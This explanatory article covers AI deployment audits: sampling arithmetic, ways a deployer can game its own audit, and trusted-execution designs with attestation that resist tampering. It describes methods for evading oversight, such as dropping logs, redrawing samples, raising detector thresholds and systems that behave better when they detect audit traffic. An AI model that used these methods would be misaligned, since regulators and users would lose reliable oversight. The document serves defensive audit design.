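# Keeping an AI deployer from manipulating its own audit: signed records, random sampling and anomaly thresholds inside a protected boundary

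## What an audit sample shows, and who controls it

An audit of a deployed AI system is an independent check of whether the system keeps to a stated rule in actual use. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system. The auditor, which may be a regulator, a public institute or a private firm, checks the deployer's claims and reports a finding. The reviewer reads individual interactions and decides whether each one breaks the rule. The reviewer may be a member of the auditor's staff, an outside specialist or another AI model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) raises the question of who audits the auditor when the reviewer is an AI model.

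A busy system handles far more interactions than anyone can read, so the auditor examines a sample and draws conclusions about the rest, as financial auditors have done for decades. Those conclusions are only as reliable as the process that produced the sample. In an AI audit, the deployer normally runs the logging software, the random selection and the detectors that pick out odd cases, so it can pass the audit without behaving well.

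Some designs move these steps into software that the deployer hosts but cannot alter without being detected. The software usually runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that the hardware isolates even from the machine's owner. The auditor checks which code is running there through attestation, a statement signed with a key that traces back to the hardware maker.

### From a user's request to a finding

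In an invented example, a pharmacy chain's chat assistant is audited against a rule that it must never advise changing the dose of a prescription medicine and must send such questions to a pharmacist. A customer writes that her blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy and asks whether she can take half. The assistant breaks the rule by replying that half a tablet should be fine. The deployer normally makes the six decisions that determine whether the auditor learns of this violation: what to log, how much to sample, how to draw the sample, which detector to use, where to set its threshold and what to hand over.

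An audit sample can contain only what the system logged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers of AI agents responsible for building the logging architecture and deployers responsible for configuring it to the agent's setting. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions about which events the system captures automatically, which it misses, how much detail it records, and how the operator will reduce overhead without losing critical events. If the pharmacy logs only the time and length of each conversation, reviewers can't tell whether the assistant gave advice on a dose. Even the text of the conversation may not be enough. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also recording the model version, prompt policies, retrieval and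 tool settings, and any safety layers, so that a reviewer can reconstruct the system that produced the answer.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in its Annex I. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Zhao proposes requiring anyone who makes a checkable claim about an AI agent to name the policy, the scope, the records that would settle the claim, and who writes those records.

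Next the deployer sets the sampling rate, which is the probability that a given interaction goes to review, and runs the draw, which selects interactions at random. At a rate of 1%, a program might generate a random number between 0 and 1 for the dizzy customer's conversation and select it if the number is below 0.01. The auditor receives a list of the selected conversations, but can't tell from it whether the program ran once, twenty times or not at all.

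A detector provides a second way to select interactions for review. It gives each interaction an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from a reference pattern such as the assistant's usual replies, and sends any that score above the threshold to the reviewer. The reply about half a tablet might score high because the assistant usually refers such questions to a pharmacist, or low because it is short, polite and on topic. If the threshold is high enough, the reply goes unflagged in either case.

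The deployer then hands over the sample as full transcripts, transcripts redacted for privacy, or summaries. It also decides who can query the logs. The reviewer judges what the deployer provides, and the auditor uses those judgments to report how many of the interactions examined contained violations.

### Estimating a rate, or looking for suspects

An auditor can use a random sample to estimate how often the system breaks the rule, and anomaly flagging to look for particular cases that deserve attention. The US regulator of company auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), makes this distinction in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*. An auditor may select items that are "suspicious, unusual, or particularly risk-prone", but that is not audit sampling, and the auditor cannot project the results to the whole population.

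Suppose the pharmacy's detector flags 400 conversations and the reviewer finds violations in 60 of them. That 15% rate applies only to the flagged conversations, and the auditor still knows next to nothing about the rest. If she instead draws a random sample of 1,000 conversations and finds one violation, she can estimate that about 0.1% of all conversations break the rule, with a margin of error she can calculate. However, the random sample may miss all 60 violations that the detector caught. An audit can sensibly use both methods as long as nobody adds their results together.

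(Financial auditors use the word "anomaly" in another sense, for an error that is demonstrably unrepresentative of the population. Here it means only a high score from a detector.)

Whether a system is fit for use usually depends on its failure rate. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) argues that conformance should mean a failure rate under a declared mix of uses, with a stated confidence and an expiry date, because a benchmark score describes a model rather than the deployment to which obligations apply. A low failure rate for the whole deployment can still hide a high rate for a small group of users. If 1,000 of the pharmacy's 100,000 conversations are in Polish, a 1% sample will contain about ten of them, too few to support any conclusion about Polish speakers. According to deVadoss, a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of traffic requires, under proportional sampling,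 a total sample 100 times the size needed to audit that group alone.

### The chance of drawing a violation

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant handles 100,000 interactions in the audited period, and 100 of them (0.1%) are violations. At a sampling rate of 1%, the reviewer can expect about 1,000 interactions. How likely is the sample to include at least one violation?

It is easier to work out the chance that all of them escape. The draw passes over any given violation with probability 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If the draw treats each interaction independently, it passes over all 100 with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.37. The chance of drawing at least one is what remains:

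1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The expected number of violations in the sample is 100 × 0.01 = 1. About 37% of draws have no violation, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more. The draws with several violations offset those with none, so the average is still one.

If each item is sampled independently with probability p, the chance of finding at least one of k violations is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives this formula and a second one for draws of a fixed number of items. For a draw of exactly 1,000 items from 100,000, the two agree to a tenth of a percentage point. They differ more in small populations. With 50 violations among 100 items and a 1% sampling rate, the chance of finding one is 0.50 for the fixed-size draw and 0.395 for the item-by-item draw.

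The formula gives these chances of drawing at least one violation from the pharmacy's 100,000 interactions:

| Sampling rate | Expected number to review | 1 violation | 10 violations | 100 violations | 500 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random sampling is therefore good at catching frequent violations but likely to miss rare ones. If a single violation would be a disaster, a 1% sample is close to useless, so the auditor has to read everything or rely on a detector.

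A clean sample also doesn't rule out violations. Under the standard exact bound that deVadoss adopts for certification, an auditor who finds no violations in 1,000 interactions can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. For the pharmacy, that limit is about 300 violations, three times the number that actually occurred. Financial auditors use the same reasoning with smaller samples. The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, gives the example of an auditor who will tolerate a deviation rate of 5% and finds no deviations in 60 items. She may accept that result, because a population with a true rate of 5% would produce a sample with no deviations less than one time in twenty. If she finds two or more deviations, she may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is too high.

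### What has to be true for the 63% to hold

The calculation depends on a complete population, a draw that nobody chose, unchanged behaviour and honest review. The arithmetic cannot supply any of them.

The population has to contain every interaction in the audited period. If 90 of the pharmacy's 100 violations never reach the log, the draw can find only the other ten, and the chance of catching at least one falls from 63% to about 10%. A larger sample cannot recover the missing 90, because even the entire log would show at most ten violations. The PCAOB sampling standard includes the same warning for accounts, that sampling the recorded items will not reveal the omitted ones. To find those, the auditor has to select from another source that includes them, such as shipping documents when checking for unrecorded sales.

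Nobody may choose the result of the draw, including by redrawing until a convenient sample turns up. When the holder of the data makes the selection, it has a reason to pick flattering items, and Karamuk and colleagues observe that "nobody else saw the coin". The 1% in the formula then gives the size of the sample but not the chance that a violation enters it.

The system also has to behave the same way in the sampled interactions as in the rest. The PCAOB evidence standard cautions about a similar problem with people, who may perform a procedure differently when an auditor is watching. In deVadoss's model, a system whose true failure rate is r recognises audit traffic with probability d and then cuts its failures by a fraction e, so the audit measures r(1 − de) instead of r. A system that recognises half the audit traffic and never fails when it does will appear to fail half as often as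 it really does. A sealed audit is meant to prevent this by keeping the choice of interactions secret until the system has acted.

Last, the reviewer has to recognise a violation and report it. Auditors class failures to do so as non-sampling risk, which a larger sample does not reduce. If the pharmacy's reviewer spots only 80% of the violations she reviews, the chance that the audit reports at least one drops from 63% to 55%. If she works for the deployer and has reasons to be lenient, that chance could drop to zero. deVadoss concedes that a deployer who controls this judgment corrupts even a sealed audit at the source, and concludes that the judging must be independent.

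### Who selects the sample in a financial audit

Financial auditing has settled rules on several of these points. The main international text is International Standard on Auditing 530, which the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes as *ISA (UK) 530* (2022). Its main selection requirement begins "The auditor shall select", which gives the job to the auditor rather than the company under audit, and every item in the population must have a chance of selection. The Australian standard-setter, AUASB, uses the same wording. Under the PCAOB standard, all items should likewise have an opportunity to be selected, ideally from the entire period under audit.

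An auditor can satisfy the "a chance" requirement with haphazard selection, which means picking items without a structured technique while trying to avoid bias. That is too weak for the detection formula, which needs a known probability of selection for each item. The FRC text requires known probabilities only for statistical sampling, where it does not allow haphazard selection.

Under the FRC text, the auditor also gathers evidence that the population is complete. If she cannot examine a selected item, perhaps because the company has lost the paperwork, and no suitable alternative procedure exists, she must count the item as a deviation or a misstatement. Under such a rule, a deployer would gain nothing by claiming to have lost an awkward transcript.

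Even an independent auditor can sample from the wrong population. In January 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned a small firm, SS Accounting and Auditing, over its audits of China Green Agriculture. According to the law firm King & Spalding, in *PCAOB Sanctions Accounting Firm and Partner for Multiple Violations* (2025), the regulator found that the auditor had improperly limited the set of sales from which it selected transactions. This excluded from testing more than 80% of the revenue of one of the company's larger segments, equal to 23% of total sales in one year and 27% in the next. The PCAOB revoked the firm's registration and imposed a $65,000 penalty for this and other failings (PCAOB, 2025). The firm and its owner settled without admitting the findings. The auditor narrowed the population in this case, but in an AI audit the deployer can do so by deciding what to log.

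### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A financial auditor can often check a company's books with its bank or customers. An AI auditor may have only the deployer's own digital records. The deployer can edit these without leaving a trace, and privacy or trade secrecy may prevent it from handing them over in full. Three cryptographic tools help with these problems.

A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, even the slightest change gives a different one, and in practice nobody can find two pieces of data with the same hash. An auditor who holds the hash of a transcript can therefore tell whether the transcript she later receives is the same one.

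The holder of a secret key uses it to put a digital signature on a statement, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed exactly these words, but not that the words are true, so the pharmacy could sign a false log entry as easily as an honest one.

A commitment fixes data without revealing it. In the scheme of Karamuk and colleagues, the data holder hashes each item, joins the hash to a random value called a salt, hashes again and publishes the final hash. The salt stops outsiders from guessing a short record, hashing the guess and looking for a match. To open the commitment later, the holder discloses the item and its salt, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

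The deployer has to commit before anyone knows which interactions the draw will select, since otherwise it could rewrite only those. Committing adds little overhead. On a laptop, Karamuk and colleagues needed 200 milliseconds to commit to 100,000 items, the size of the pharmacy's population, and each item added about 67 bytes. Their guarantee covers only the committed items. If the pharmacy leaves out its 100 violations and commits to the other 99,900 interactions, every later check will succeed.

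## How a deployer can distort its own audit

A deployer that controls the audit's settings can break any of the assumptions behind the pharmacy's 63% chance of detection. It can also change the detector or the terms used to report the result.

| What the deployer does | Assumption it breaks | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves interactions out of the log | The population is complete | The estimate describes only the recorded interactions, however large the sample |
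| Chooses the sample or repeats the draw | Chance alone selects each interaction | The estimate is too low and its margin of error is meaningless |
| Answers the auditor differently from users | The system behaves the same way inside and outside the audit | The estimate is right for the audit traffic and wrong for everyone else |
| Changes the detector or its threshold | Flags follow a fixed rule | Fewer violations reach the reviewer, though a random sample still gives the same estimate |
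| Picks the reporting period or the definitions | The auditor knows what the figure counts | The figure may be correct, but for a flattering period or a narrow rule |
| Influences the review | The reviewer recognises and reports violations | Violations in the sample go uncounted |

### Leaving interactions out of the population

When 90 of the pharmacy's 100 violations are missing from the log, a 1% random sample has about a 10% chance of including one, compared with 63% if the log were complete. The cause could be as ordinary as an old version of the phone app that never sends its transcripts. The log still holds 99,910 of the 100,000 interactions, so a rough comparison with the chain's traffic figures would probably not reveal the gap.

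To get back to a 63% chance of detection, the auditor would have to sample about 9,550 conversations, or 9.6% of the log. She would still estimate a violation rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate, because the missing conversations are mostly violations. If the software had lost nine in ten conversations at random, she would have far fewer to sample, but the violation rate among them would still be about 0.1%.

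### Selecting what the reviewer sees

A deployer that draws the audit sample can pick the interactions itself, or redraw until it likes the result. A company can similarly bias a dataset that it publishes to prove its system is fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which this kind of biased sampling made an unfair system look fair.

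A deployer can also tamper with the anomaly detector, either by raising its threshold or by including the bad replies in the detector's reference pattern. The auditor then sees fewer flags and no sign that anything has changed.

### Answering the auditor differently from users

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients reported cleaner hospitals during periods of inspection. Software that can recognise the auditor's questions can change its behaviour for those questions alone.

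Garcia Bourrée and colleagues model this for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as approving a loan. They measure fairness by demographic parity, which compares the share of people in two groups who get a yes. The auditor sends a batch of test cases, and the platform runs them through the model its users get. If the answers favour one group, the platform changes as few answers as it can to give both groups the same share of yeses, then sends the auditor the edited list while its users still get the original model.

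The auditor checks whether the platform's answers are fair and whether they look honest. To judge their honesty, she needs prior knowledge of what an honest platform might answer, such as a set of cases with known correct outcomes.

An auditor's prior knowledge doesn't help her if it is public. Suppose she compares the platform's answers with a public dataset and tolerates 15% disagreement. The platform can download the same dataset, look for a set of answers that is fair and within the tolerance, and send that. The proof assumes that such a set exists, since otherwise the auditor could conclude that the platform was unfair without asking it anything.

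A private dataset gives the auditor a better chance of detecting manipulation, because the platform has to guess which changes will look suspicious. In the paper's model, her chance depends on how far her own labels are from perfect fairness, relative to how much disagreement she tolerates between those labels and the platform's answers. If her labels are perfectly fair, a platform that edits its answers towards fairness never moves them further from the labels, so she cannot detect the editing. If her tolerance is as small as the distance from her labels to the nearest fair answers, detection is certain.

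The researchers then measured how much unfairness a platform could hide on two datasets. The first was US census records from Minnesota. Models predicted whether a person had a job, and the researchers compared people recorded as "white alone" with everyone else. The second was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A model predicted attributes such as smiling, and the researchers compared the results by gender. To edit the answers, they repurposed four standard methods for making models fairer. On both datasets the platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in most cases was nearly all of the original unfairness.

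The researchers tested whether a larger audit would catch the manipulation, using between 100 and 5,000 test cases and a tolerance based on the error rate of the best model they could train. As the audit grew, the gap that the platform could hide shrank to zero for smiling but never reached zero for the other CelebA attribute or either employment model. Smiling is easy to recognise, so unmanipulated models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a tight tolerance. In a harder task, she can't distinguish an edited answer from an ordinary error.

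These are worst-case figures. The platform recognises every test case and sees the whole batch before it answers, and demographic parity is the easiest fairness measure to manipulate because it ignores whether the answers are correct. The experiments involved no real platform and show only what a dishonest platform could hide.

A platform can pass an audit by changing very few answers if the gap between groups is only slightly larger than the auditor will accept. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the platform has to change at least (d − ε) × n answers, where d is the true gap, ε is the gap the auditor will accept and n is the number of test cases from the smaller group. If d exceeds ε by 0.01 and the auditor sends 400 cases, half from each group, changing two answers is enough.

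The auditor can plant canaries, which are test cases whose true answers she already has, perhaps because she got them as an ordinary customer. By the paper's formula, 20 canaries among the 400 cases would catch those two changes only about 10% of the time, even if the platform could not tell which cases were canaries.

In 2022 Yan and Zhang showed that an auditor who knows what type of model a platform uses may need fewer questions if she chooses each one based on the previous answers. They tested the idea only on simple linear models and small datasets. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) then proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if the platform's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing the questions beats random sampling for estimating demographic parity. This is because the model's answer to one question reveals nothing about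 how it would answer any other.

The proof covers yes-or-no classifiers and two groups, and assumes that the auditor knows the model type. It also assumes that the platform answers truthfully during the audit and cheats only by swapping its model afterwards for one that gives the same answers to the questions already asked. A platform that edits its answers during the audit, as in the 2025 model, violates this assumption. The 2024 result is therefore a reason not to expect much from clever questioning, but it doesn't show that a random sample is safe from a platform that lies.

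### Choosing the period and the definitions

The pharmacy could count a reply as dose advice only if it names a number of milligrams, so "Half a tablet should be fine" would comply with the rule. It could also start the audited period just after it replaced a faulty version of the assistant. In both cases the reported rate could still be accurate.

A deployer that reports repeatedly has more room for such choices. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a fairness score in each of 12 rounds, along with the size of the sample behind it. In the rounds that the auditor checks, she learns the true score. She flags the company if the gap between the two scores is larger than

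1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the reported score and n the reported sample size. This is her allowance for chance. For a score of 0.5 it is about 0.031 with a sample of 1,000 and 0.098 with a sample of 100, so a company that reports a smaller sample gets more leeway.

The simulated company uses one of five strategies:

- **Delay:** it reports the score from two rounds earlier.
- **Drift:** it adds 0.05 to every score.
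- **Cherry-picking:** it calculates five versions of the score and reports the best.
- **Attrition:** when the score is poor, it cuts the sample from 1,000 to 100 and adds 0.05.
- **Honesty only under audit:** it adds 0.05 in the rounds that it knows the auditor will skip.

The auditor caught plain drift the first time she looked under all five audit policies. Cherry-picking raised the score by about 0.045 on average, and an auditor who checked every third round usually caught it at her first or second check. Delay gained the company nothing on average because the true score was as likely to rise as to fall, but it would help a company whose system was steadily getting worse.

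Four of the five policies failed to detect attrition because a gap of 0.05 is within the allowance for a sample of 100. The fifth, which also required a sample of at least 500, detected it. None of the five detected the company that was honest only when audited.

Attrition also shifts harm onto people left out of the reports the auditor sees. Burnat and Davidson measure harm as the number of people affected multiplied by the gap in the score. Under plain drift, with an audit every third round, the harm to people included in the reports came to 400 over the unaudited rounds. Under attrition it fell to 39, but the harm to people left out rose from zero to 534. The minimum sample size exposed the company, but those people were still missing from the figures.

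The failure against the last strategy depends on the generous assumption that the company knows the whole audit schedule in advance, even when it is randomly generated. Burnat and Davidson expect that a secret draw would remove the company's guarantee of escaping, but they did not simulate one. They also chose their parameters to match published summaries of EU platform data and did not use any platform's individual records. The simulation therefore shows what an adaptive company could do under these rules, but gives no evidence that any company has done it.

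Fixing the definition in advance rules out some of these choices but creates another. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that knows the auditor's scoring rule and pass mark, and maximises its own benefit, such as user engagement, while still passing. If two posts express the same hatred of women but the rule gives one of them a lower score, the platform can improve its measured score by showing that one instead, even though users see just as much hatred.

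### Influencing the review

If the reviewer lets half the violations pass, the estimated rate falls by half. She may do this even if the deployer never asks her to. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when a central fund paid them than when the audited firm did. They also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

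The deployer can also decide what the auditor may examine. Pymetrics, which sells AI hiring tools, helped frame its auditors' questions. HireVue, which sells similar tools, commissioned its audit, controlled the scope and required anyone who read the results to sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Raji and colleagues, the HireVue audit covered the documentation of just one of the company's assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. These arrangements left the audits open to influence, but they don't show that either company hid a violation.

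### Deliberate manipulation and ordinary error

The clearest evidence of deliberate distortion comes from advertising. Japanese regulators looked for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database where anyone can search for ads on Facebook and Instagram. A Reuters investigation (Carrier Management, 2025) quotes internal documents in which Meta staff recognised these searches as a "simple test" of the company's performance. The staff set out to manage what they called the "prevalence perception" of scam ads, and identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most. According to Godinot and colleagues' summary of the report, Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that came up.

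Meta disputes this account of its motives. A spokesperson said the removals were part of genuine enforcement, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The deletions did remove scam ads that users in Japan would have seen, but the regulators could no longer use their search results to judge the ads they hadn't searched for. The case involved a search tool, not a formal audit, but it shows what can happen when a company can see which items its regulator is checking.

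Most of the other evidence is ambiguous. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to file a record in a public database each time they remove a post or otherwise restrict a user. Large platforms also publish their own totals, so outsiders can compare the two. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined all 353 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They found that a "remarkable fraction" of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X.

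The European Commission standardised the platforms' reports in 2025, but large mismatches remain. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for the second half of that year, using 630 million database records. The figures below cover actions platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms of service, and the two columns should roughly agree.

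| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

An auditor sampling the database would miss almost all of YouTube's actions of this kind and all of X's. Some of the existing records are hard to believe. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, although it acted on the content the day it appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but filed no record of a fully automated decision.

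Nothing in the data shows that anyone meant to deceive. A platform that wanted to hide its actions probably wouldn't publish the larger number itself. The mismatch also runs in the other direction. For actions that began with a user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat filed 1,755,538 database records but reported only 2,961. Trujillo and colleagues list errors, different readings of the law, different counting methods and separate technical systems as possible causes, and say that the data are not enough to tell which applies. The comparison also cannot reveal actions that a platform left out of both sources. The law may still hold the platform responsible. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that a failure to file records can count as non-compliance and lead to an investigation.

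Two cases involving Facebook data are similarly unclear. Researchers in the data-sharing programme Social Science One received data that turned out to contain errors, and Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite both as discrepancies between what auditors saw and what the platform did. Godinot and colleagues class them as practical difficulties and discuss manipulation separately, which fits the evidence better because neither paper shows intent to manipulate.

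### Why an honest deployer wants these controls

The first reason is that thorough audits take staff time and storage. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each conversation, the pharmacy's 1% sample takes her 50 hours and a 10% sample takes 500. Full transcripts and records of every model setting take up space, so even an honest deployer may log less than the auditor would like.

Removing private data can also distort an audit. The pharmacy's conversations contain medical details, which it may have a duty to remove before an outsider reads the conversations. If it also removes drug names and doses, the reviewer can no longer tell whether the assistant broke the rule. Records in the DSA database also must not contain personal data.

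Auditors also need to check a deployer's claim that privacy limits explain errors in its figures. YouTube's reported monthly audience in the Netherlands was 47 million, though the country has 18 million people. Google attributed possible overcounting to privacy limits on tracking people across devices, but Trujillo and colleagues note that the figures referred to signed-in users. Google could presumably have used their accounts to avoid counting the same person on several devices.

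False alarms are another good reason to adjust the settings. A detector that flags too many harmless conversations wastes the reviewer's time, so the pharmacy may raise the threshold to improve the audit. Stricter rules can also flag honest companies. Burnat and Davidson warn that their minimum sample of 500 would flag a service that has few users. In their simulation, an honest company whose scores varied only by chance was flagged in about 5% of audited rounds. The auditor can allow for more chance variation to keep the risk near 5% across all the rounds she checks, but then takes longer to catch a company that cherry-picks. With an audit every third round, the average delay rose from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

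## The protected boundary: isolation, attestation and keys

Moving the audit software inside a protected boundary helps only if the auditor can tell which software the deployer's machine is running, even if the deployer lies about it.

### What an auditor can learn from outside

The obvious approach is to question the system and see whether the answers fit. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a narrower problem, whether a customer can tell when a company sells access to a large language model but secretly serves a compressed copy. The copy stores the model's numbers at lower precision and costs less to run.

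The researchers trained classifiers on 10,000 samples per version to distinguish the outputs of four models from those of their compressed copies. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family, and a one-line hidden instruction could usually make it claim to be a different model. Compression barely changed benchmark scores. On a standard knowledge test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% and its compressed copy 77.8%.

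A statistical comparison with outputs from a trusted copy did better on large models, but failed when the provider used the compressed version for only 20% of requests. The test then raised an alarm about 5% of the time, as often as it would for an honest provider. A provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

The best signal came from the probabilities that a model assigns to each word fragment it produces. To use them, the auditor needs her own copy of the model and a provider willing to disclose the probabilities, which also vary with hardware and software. Exact comparison of outputs fails because of the same variation. Over 100 queries, with random sampling turned off, the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of the researchers' local copies.

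Logging software is even harder to check from outside. If the pharmacy's logger silently drops 90 conversations, the assistant still gives customers the same replies. Cai and colleagues conclude that trusted hardware offers the most robust protection against swaps of this kind, if the customer trusts the hardware manufacturer.

### How a trusted execution environment works

In a TEE, the processor isolates one program or one virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) by setting aside memory that nothing else on the machine can read. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), this blocks even the operating system's kernel, which normally has access to everything, and the hardware also disables debugging tools. Software isolation alone would be weaker, because an administrator could bypass it by loading other kernel software.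 In most current designs the processor also encrypts the protected memory. The pharmacy can still cut the power, unplug the network or delete files.

Next comes measurement. As the machine loads each component, the hardware hashes it and folds the hash into a register:

new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the component).

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. If the pharmacy changes one line of the logging program, or a setting that loads with it, the final value changes.

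A measurement may not include settings that the system loads later. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a test environment for AI agents that has this gap. The hardware's signed statement covers the kernel and startup files, but it does not directly cover the restrictions that KNOX works out for each user request, so the statement alone cannot show that KNOX put them in place. The researchers suggest adding these restrictions to a register as future work. An anomaly threshold that the software reads from a file after launch would also need to be added.

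The hardware then signs the measurement with an attestation key, which it never releases. The manufacturer certifies this key, usually through a chain of certificates, each authenticating the next. The auditor checks the chain from the manufacturer's published root certificate down to the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends generating the key on the chip itself. If the factory generates it elsewhere and copies it in, someone could keep a copy and forge attestations.

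The auditor's check has five steps:

1. She sends the TEE a nonce, a random number that she uses only once.
2. The TEE asks the hardware for a signed statement containing the measurement and the nonce.
3. She checks the signature and follows the certificates to the manufacturer.
4. She checks that the nonce is hers, which rules out a statement saved from an earlier day when the machine ran the right software.
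5. She compares the measurement with a reference value, which she obtained by reviewing the source code, building the program and hashing the result.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, divides attestation among three roles in its architecture, RFC 9334. The attester produces evidence about its own state. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and the manufacturer's endorsements. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to trust. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies these roles to records of what an AI agent did.

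In the pharmacy audit, the attester is the TEE in the pharmacy's data centre and the relying party is the auditor. She can run the verifier herself or use an independent service. If the pharmacy ran the verifier and reported the result, she would again have to trust the pharmacy.

If the check succeeds, she knows that a genuine chip loaded the program she approved. The program may still contain a mistake, and the pharmacy may be sending some customers to a second server with no logger.

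Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. Some newer GPUs have their own TEE and attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement in which the main processor's TEE encrypts data before sending it to the GPU's TEE, so the text is never readable as it passes between them. An auditor who wants to know which model answered has to check both attestations.

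### One conversation through the whole design

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant, its logger and its detector all run inside the boundary. The customer who wants to halve her blood-pressure tablets sends her message, and a design that combines all the parts would handle it like this:

1. **Entry.** Her app opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the boundary, so the pharmacy's other servers carry the message without being able to read it. The assistant drafts its reply that half a tablet should be fine.
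2. **Recording.** The software takes the next number from a counter, say 48,211, and writes an entry with the time, the text and the model version.
3. **Scoring.** The detector gives the conversation an anomaly score of 0.62. The threshold is 0.80, so the software does not flag it.
4. **Draw.** The software combines a secret value with the record number to make a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The result is 0.004, which is below the sampling rate of 0.01, so the conversation goes to review. The reply already exists, so the assistant cannot improve it.
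5. **Signing.** The software signs the record and only then sends the customer her reply. The pharmacy cannot keep the reply and lose the record by cutting the power between the two.
6. **Release.** The software encrypts the transcript so that only the auditor can open it, and gives the file to an ordinary pharmacy server to store and forward.

At the end of the period, the software signs a summary with the final count and the numbers of the selected records. If record 48,211 is on the list but its transcript never arrives, the auditor can count it as a violation, just as a financial auditor following the FRC's standard treats a missing document as a deviation.

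The deployer can run some parts of this system outside the boundary without weakening the audit.

| Part | Where it belongs | What happens if it is on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Inside | The deployer can sign invented or rewritten records |
| Draw secret | Inside | The deployer can predict which conversations face review and behave well only in those |
| Detector | Inside | The deployer can give bad replies low scores |
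| Threshold | Inside, and part of the measurement | The deployer can raise it until nothing is flagged |
| Counter | Inside | The deployer can delete a conversation and reuse its number |
| AI model | Inside if the audit must prove which model replied | With the model outside, the records show the reply but only the deployer's word for its source |
| Encrypted records | Outside | Keeping them inside uses scarce protected memory and gains little, since the deployer can't read them or alter them unnoticed |
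| Verifier | Outside, under the auditor's control | If the deployer runs it, a favourable verdict means nothing |

The signing key and the draw secret have to stay secret. The detector, threshold and counter mainly need protection from changes, although a deployer that knows the threshold may be able to train its system to stay just below it.

Every extra program inside the protected boundary gives the auditor more code to review and may introduce mistakes that an attacker could exploit, although putting everything inside would be simpler.

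### Creating a signing key inside the boundary

If the pharmacy creates the signing key and copies it into the TEE, it can keep a copy and sign whatever it likes. The software therefore has to create the key inside the boundary, and the auditor needs proof that it did.

KNOX shows how to provide this proof. When the protected virtual machine starts, it generates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one in protected memory. It then requests an attestation from the hardware and puts the public key in a field reserved for the program's own data. The hardware signs the measurement and the public key together. An auditor who trusts the measured program not to reveal its secret key can then trust signatures that match the public key. If the pharmacy runs a modified program that leaks the key, the measurement changes and the auditor's check fails.

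This method also saves time. In tests on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, a hardware attestation took roughly 4 milliseconds, while a signature with the software's own key took about 0.1 milliseconds. A busy service can therefore sign each record without a new hardware attestation each time.

Duddu and colleagues built KNOX as a regulatory sandbox, an environment where regulators can watch an AI system before its release. A planning model lists the actions an agent should need for a task. A monitor inside the TEE compares each proposed action with the list, blocks any that do not match, and records the result in a chain of hashes. A single attestation covers the entire chain, so regulators in several countries can each check it without trusting one another.

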